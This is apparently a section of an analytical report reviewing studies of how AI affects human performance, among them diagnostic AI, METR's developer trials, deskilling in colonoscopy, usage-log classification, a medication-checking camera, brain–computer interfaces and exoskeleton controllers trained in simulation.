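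Merging separate answers avoids this problem. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone because the two made different errors. As with Camelyon16, this complementarity came from a calculation rather than from doctors using the AI.

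In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts. It chooses questions about the patient's history, selects tests based on the answers, and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive. Most medical AI instead receives all the information at once.

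EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Neither news report describes a group of physicians who used MAI-DxO. The study therefore gives *H* and *A* but not *T*, so it shows that the AI outperformed physicians but not how much it would help them. Textbooks and online references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so they could benefit from outside information.

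The physicians would have had little to add to the AI, however. If their errors on the complex cases were unrelated to the system's, only the physician would be right in about 6% of cases, and only the system in about 53%. When exactly one of them was right, it would be the system about nine times out of ten. A physician would therefore need very good reasons to overrule it, which adds to the doubts the 2023 federal plan raised about relying on a human in the loop. If the same cases are hard for both, as seems likely, the physician could add even less.

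These cases were simulated and chosen for difficulty, and the system was compared with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That study would test the system on real patients, but as described it would still not measure how well physicians do with its help.

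### Software developers, from 2025 to 2026

The best-known trial in software found that AI made developers slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

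The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Because they had described each task before a coin flip decided whether AI was allowed, AI could not make them look more productive just by producing more code. But they knew their projects well and had to meet high standards, which left less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

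By February 2026 METR no longer regarded its first trial as a guide to current tools. Developers had adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a task while the person does something else. METR (2026) had begun a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the 10 who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18%, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more. Among the 47 new recruits the estimated cut was 4%, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, and both groups' ranges include no effect.

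METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they withheld tasks they did not want to do unaided. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, a saving of 25% overall. If she withholds four of the five that AI would speed up, the trial includes only one such task among six, and the measured saving is about 8%.

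Other problems are harder to correct for. METR had lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some developers also chose different kinds of work because they had AI, so the time saved on a task may not equal the value gained.

METR also surveyed people about their use of AI tools around March 2026, asking separately about the speed and the value they gained (METR, 2026). METR calls surveys a "flawed but useful" addition to other evidence, the worst flaw being that respondents struggle with complicated quantitative questions. Their answers can be far off, as in the first trial, where the developers' impression differed from the measured result by almost 40 percentage points.

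Neither trial tested the AI alone, so neither can show complementarity. The omission matters more now that an agent can finish a task unattended. If a developer gives an agent a bug to fix and approves the fix an hour later, a trial would measure her as working faster, even though the AI has largely replaced her on that task.

### Skill after regular use

All these trials measured performance while people had the AI, but deskilling appears only when they work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling at clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the video image. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the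 doctor finds at least one growth of a kind that can become cancer.

The rate was lower in the later period, possibly because doctors who were used to the highlighting had become worse at searching for themselves. But the study was observational, with no random assignment to AI use and no comparison group of doctors who never had it. Changes in the patients or the clinics' workload between the two periods could also explain the drop. Even if AI caused it, the doctors may have been paying less attention without having lost any skill, and attention might recover quickly.

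A stronger design would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then test all the doctors without it. Bastani and colleagues did something similar with high school students in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later test without it than those who had practiced unaided. This is evidence about failing to acquire a skill, and it may not apply to experts losing one they already have.

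### What usage logs can show

Trials cover a small part of what people do with AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, covers far more by classifying conversations with the company's Claude models. An AI model sorts the conversations into five patterns:

| Pattern | What the user does | Anthropic's category |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task | Automation |
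| Feedback loop | Reports errors back until the task works | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines the work together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for explanations | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |

Augmentation had a larger share of chatbot conversations than automation in the first report. Automation moved narrowly ahead in the September 2025 edition, and augmentation led again in January 2026. The two shares are close enough that a new feature or a different mix of users could reverse the order. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software automate much more than chatbot users do.

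These categories describe the style of a conversation, while augmentation as defined earlier depends on the result. A user may refine an essay with Claude and end up with a worse one than she would have written alone, but the index would count the conversation as augmentation. Another user may ask Claude to make a routine table and use the time saved to improve the rest of her report. The index would count that conversation as automation.

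The logs provide even less evidence about jobs. They don't record whether anyone used the output, what the person would have done without AI, or whether an employer later hired or dismissed anyone. If AI lets each translator handle twice as many documents, an agency could halve its staff, or it could lower its prices and attract enough work to keep everyone. The conversations would look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires records of employment and pay from firms that use AI and comparable firms that don't.

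## Small device studies: AI in wearables, implants and exoskeletons

Studies of AI in wearable and implanted devices, two of the 2016 plan's four settings, usually have fewer than ten participants and sometimes only one. The trials of mental work were larger, enrolling from 16 developers to more than 100,000 women. Researchers in the device studies measure each person with and without the device, so differences between people don't affect the comparison.

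Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*, tested eight healthy adults in a hip exoskeleton, a motorized frame that helps swing the thighs. Each person walked without the device, then with it switched off, then with it on, then with it off again, and finally without it. Averaging the repeated conditions cancels out any steady change over the session, such as growing tiredness.

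All eight participants used less energy with the device on than without it. If the device made no difference, that would happen by chance only about once in 256 experiments, so eight people can be enough to show an effect. But these were healthy people aged 18 to 44 who walked on a treadmill at one speed for about six minutes at a time. The experiment can't show whether the benefit would last for months, whether a frail 75-year-old would benefit, or whether anyone would want to wear the device for everyday errands.

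It is often more useful to compare these devices with whatever the person uses now, and to run the same device with its AI on and off, than to test for complementarity. Testing for complementarity means comparing the person and the AI together with each of them alone, and the AI's performance alone is often irrelevant here. An exoskeleton has to move its wearer, so it doesn't matter whether it can cross a room by itself. A language model can write sentences faster than a paralyzed man can, but they are not what he wants to say.

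It also matters whether a device restores a lost ability or raises a healthy person's ability above normal. Speaking at fifty words a minute would greatly help someone who can barely speak, but it would slow down anyone who talks normally.

### A camera that checks medication

The 2016 plan described a possible assistant that points out mistakes in a medical procedure. In October 2024 researchers reported a wearable camera that does nearly this for injected drugs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers develop first AI enabled wearable camera to detect drug errors* explains that the camera is meant to detect vial swaps, in which a clinician fills a syringe from the wrong vial or the syringe has the wrong label.

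The University of Washington's *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors* describes an image-recognition model trained on video of 13 anesthesia providers drawing up drugs 418 times in operating rooms. The model must identify the vial and syringe in the clinician's hands and ignore others on the table. Because fingers often cover the label, it uses cues such as the container's size and shape, the color of the cap and the size of the print. In testing, it detected 99.6% of vial swaps and correctly cleared 98.8% of the transfers that were not swaps.

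Even at those rates, more than half of the camera's warnings could be wrong, because swaps are rare. According to the University of Washington release, errors occur in 5% to 10% of all drugs given, and about a fifth of those errors involve wrong vials or labels, which suggests a swap in 1% to 2% of cases. At 1%, a thousand syringes would include 10 swaps, and the camera would catch nearly all of them, but it would also raise about 12 false alarms among the other 990. Clinicians might then start to ignore it. In a survey of more than 100 anesthesia providers, most wanted accuracy above 95%, but a system that cleared only 95% of correct syringes would raise about 50 false alarms per thousand.

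The test measured the detector's performance, not how clinicians performed when using it. Hospitals already have barcode scanners that check a vial's contents, but staff under pressure sometimes skip the scan because it is an extra step. A camera that needs no action from the user could help. To show that it does, a study would have to compare how many wrong drugs reach patients with the camera and with barcodes alone.

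No such trial seems to have followed. The closest is a pilot in Uganda by Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues (2026), *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection*. They built a 145-gram head camera for about $100 that buzzes when it detects a mismatch, and clinicians wore it in eight surgical sessions. The clinicians found it comfortable and said it did not disrupt their work. The researchers did not measure how many errors it caught, how often its alarms were false or whether staff tired of them. Medication cameras are meant to improve the performance of healthy professionals, but neither study has yet shown that they do.

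### From brain activity to speech

The evidence for implants is stronger, though it comes from very few people. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed one man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling movement. He is paralyzed and his speech is very hard to understand. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, the system works as follows:

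1. Each electrode picks up the electrical activity of nearby neurons. Every 20 milliseconds, a computer counts the sharp voltage spikes at each electrode and measures the strength of the signal, giving 512 numbers in all.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the recent numbers into probabilities for each of the 39 basic sounds of American English, plus silence.
3. A language model searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the word sequences that best fit those sounds and are likely as English. When he finishes, a large language model rescores the leading candidates.
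4. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modeled on his own from before the illness can read them aloud.
5. He can correct the text and rate its accuracy. The network keeps training on new sentences as he uses it, because the brain signals drift slowly over time.

He also uses the same electrodes to control a computer cursor. When he imagines moving his right hand, a second network converts the neural activity into the cursor's direction and speed. A third decoder detects clicks.

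| Situation | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompted sentences, using his voice | 31 | More than 99% of words |
| Reading prompted sentences, mouthing silently | 50 | 96.5% of words |
| His own conversations | 56 | 53% of sentences fully correct, 13% corrected by him, 26% mostly correct |

The fastest speed and the best accuracy therefore come from different situations. Accuracy in conversation is also based on his own ratings, since only he knows what he meant to say. He rated strictly and often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect result less likely.

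Earlier implants were much less accurate. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* lists one system that reached 62 words per minute with 23.8% of words wrong, and another that reached 78 with 25% wrong. The implants were tested in different people with different conditions, so not all of the improvement is due to better AI.

The language model improves accuracy but can also make mistakes harder to notice. One sentence he marked as incorrect included the words "i want to get access to the premium waters for the anna doll". The grammar is fine, so without the correction step a listener might not realize that the decoder had failed.

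A single patient can be convincing when the effect is this large. Before the implant, he communicated at about 6 words per minute with a head-controlled mouse and 7 through an expert interpreter, and ALS does not improve by itself. Once his caregivers could start the system without a researcher present, he used it on 364 of 397 days, and he has kept a full-time job. Small studies usually leave durability and everyday value uncertain, but this one shows both over 19 months, at least for him. It doesn't show how many other people would do as well. Wires through his skin connect the implant to a cart of computers, and setup takes about 20 minutes each day.

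The comparison with a simpler aid is less one-sided for the cursor, because the better method depended on the size of the squares on the test grid. With small squares, brain control conveyed 2.9 bits of information per second, against 0.8 for eye tracking with a camera. With larger squares, eye tracking did better, at 2.6 against 1.7, and it needs no surgery. He usually used his eyes to press the system's own buttons and the brain-controlled cursor to control his computer.

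### An AI copilot for a cursor and a robotic arm

An electrode cap avoids surgery, but it records brain activity through the skull, so the signal is much weaker. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tried to compensate with an AI copilot, as their engineering school describes in *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (UCLA Samueli, 2025). A decoder turns the signals into a rough movement. The copilot combines that movement with visual information about the task to infer the user's likely goal and help steer toward it.

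Three people without a movement impairment and one man paralyzed from the waist down moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for half a second, and used a robotic arm to move four blocks. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot raised the rate of reaching cursor targets 2.1-fold for the unimpaired participants and 3.9-fold for the paralyzed man. He could complete the arm task only with the copilot, succeeding 93% of the time. UCLA Samueli reports that it took him about six and a half minutes.

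The user chooses the target, but the copilot does much of the steering, so a 3.9-fold gain doesn't mean that the system read his brain signals 3.9 times as well. Steering a cursor takes continuous small corrections, but picking one of eight known targets takes only as much information as three yes-or-no answers. If the copilot has the target locations, it can treat a shaky drift to the upper left as a choice of the upper-left target and complete the movement itself. The review lists unknown targets as a subject for future research, which suggests that the copilot's help depends on having a short list of possible goals.

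Feeding the copilot random noise in place of brain signals could separate its contribution from the user's. With eight targets, it should pick the intended one about one time in eight, and any improvement with real signals would come from the user. UCLA Samueli reports no such test, only a comparison with and without the copilot, which measures the copilot's contribution. That contribution was clearly essential in the arm task. But a robot with a camera could move four blocks without any brain signals if someone told it where to put them, so an AI-alone baseline would be useful here. The user chooses what happens, so a fair test would let him change his mind halfway or want something the copilot did not expect.

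Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not part of the team, makes a related criticism in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*. He calls the study a preliminary proof of concept, with only one patient and tasks that were not designed to resemble daily life. The patient was also paralyzed from the waist down, and people with that condition can usually move both arms, so he was standing in for people who cannot. The result therefore supports a possible way to restore ability more than it shows ability being restored. It also does not show healthy people exceeding their normal ability, since the unimpaired participants could presumably have moved a cursor faster with an ordinary mouse.

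The Next Web reported that the August 2026 US security strategy counts brain-computer interfaces as a critical technology. But the speech implant and the UCLA copilot provide no evidence that such an interface would help a healthy soldier or analyst do a job better.

### Exoskeletons trained in simulation

Exoskeletons are the main case in which AI has improved healthy people's physical performance. Their timing is difficult to get right because a motor that pushes the thigh slightly too early or too late works against the wearer, and the best timing varies with the person and the activity. Engineers used to tune it while each person walked, often for more than half an hour.

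In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) moved this work into simulation. They built a virtual body with 208 muscles, fitted it with a virtual exoskeleton and trained three neural networks together. One learned to imitate 10-second recordings of a person walking, running and climbing stairs. Another learned which muscles to contract to produce those movements, and the third learned to control the exoskeleton's motors.

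The third network used reinforcement learning. Its reward was a weighted sum of several terms, including less muscle work, good balance, smooth assistance and closeness to the recorded movement. Without the closeness terms, the easiest way to reduce muscle work would be to stop walking. These terms have the form exp(−σ*e*²), where *e* is the gap between the simulated and recorded positions. Each equals 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the gap grows, faster when σ is larger.

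A controller that works in simulation can fail on a real person, because no simulation is exact. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk in three ways:

- They modeled the straps as springs, since a real exoskeleton shifts against the body.
- They randomly varied the device's weight, friction and sensor delay, and the virtual person's strength, so the controller could not rely on one exact body or machine.
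- They gave the controller only information that a real device can measure, the angle and speed of each thigh.

Training the network took about eight hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then copied it to a real 3.2-kilogram exoskeleton without tuning the network for each wearer.

Eight able-bodied people walked on a treadmill at 1.25 meters per second, a normal walking pace. The exoskeleton cut the energy they used by an average of 24.3% compared with walking without it, with individual savings ranging from 19.9% to 30.8%. These percentages exclude the energy a person uses standing still. The average saving was 13.1% for running and 15.4% for climbing stairs.

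No later controller trained in simulation seems to have beaten the 24.3% saving. The best successor that Yuan and colleagues cite, by Barati and colleagues, reduced energy use by 15.2% at the same speed, also compared with no device. Yuan and colleagues' own controller reduced it by 19.7% compared with wearing the device switched off, but by only 9.1% compared with not wearing it. The results differ because wearing the 5.94-kilogram device switched off raised energy use from 3.11 to 3.51 watts per kilogram of body weight. Switching on the motors lowered it to 2.83, but more than half of that reduction only made up for the burden of the device.

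*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026) reports an 18.3% saving for another controller, again compared with the unpowered device. This controller ran on the same hardware as the one from Yuan and colleagues, and a comparison of the two detected no difference. Both reached the same limit on motor force, which may have left little room for better software to help.

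These experiments also did not test whether saving energy lets people walk farther or more safely. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, people's hips swung through 62 degrees instead of 44 with the motors on, though their steps did not become longer or more frequent. It is unknown whether this larger swing would be harmless over months of use.

The results also do not show that the devices restore lost ability. Luo and colleagues state that their controller is not directly suitable for people with gait impairments or amputations, because they move so differently. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) reports that researchers have generated assistance for impaired walking in simulation, but that the real-world tests it cites of simulation-trained controllers used healthy participants.

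According to *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* (2022), laboratory benefits had not yet carried over to real-world conditions, where people walk in short bouts at changing speeds. Yuan and colleagues took one participant outdoors over ramps and stairs, and the motors kept assisting smoothly, but the team did not report the energy used there. Rough ground is harder still, because the virtual body must learn to walk on it before a controller can learn how to help. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* that this requires adding vision to the simulation.
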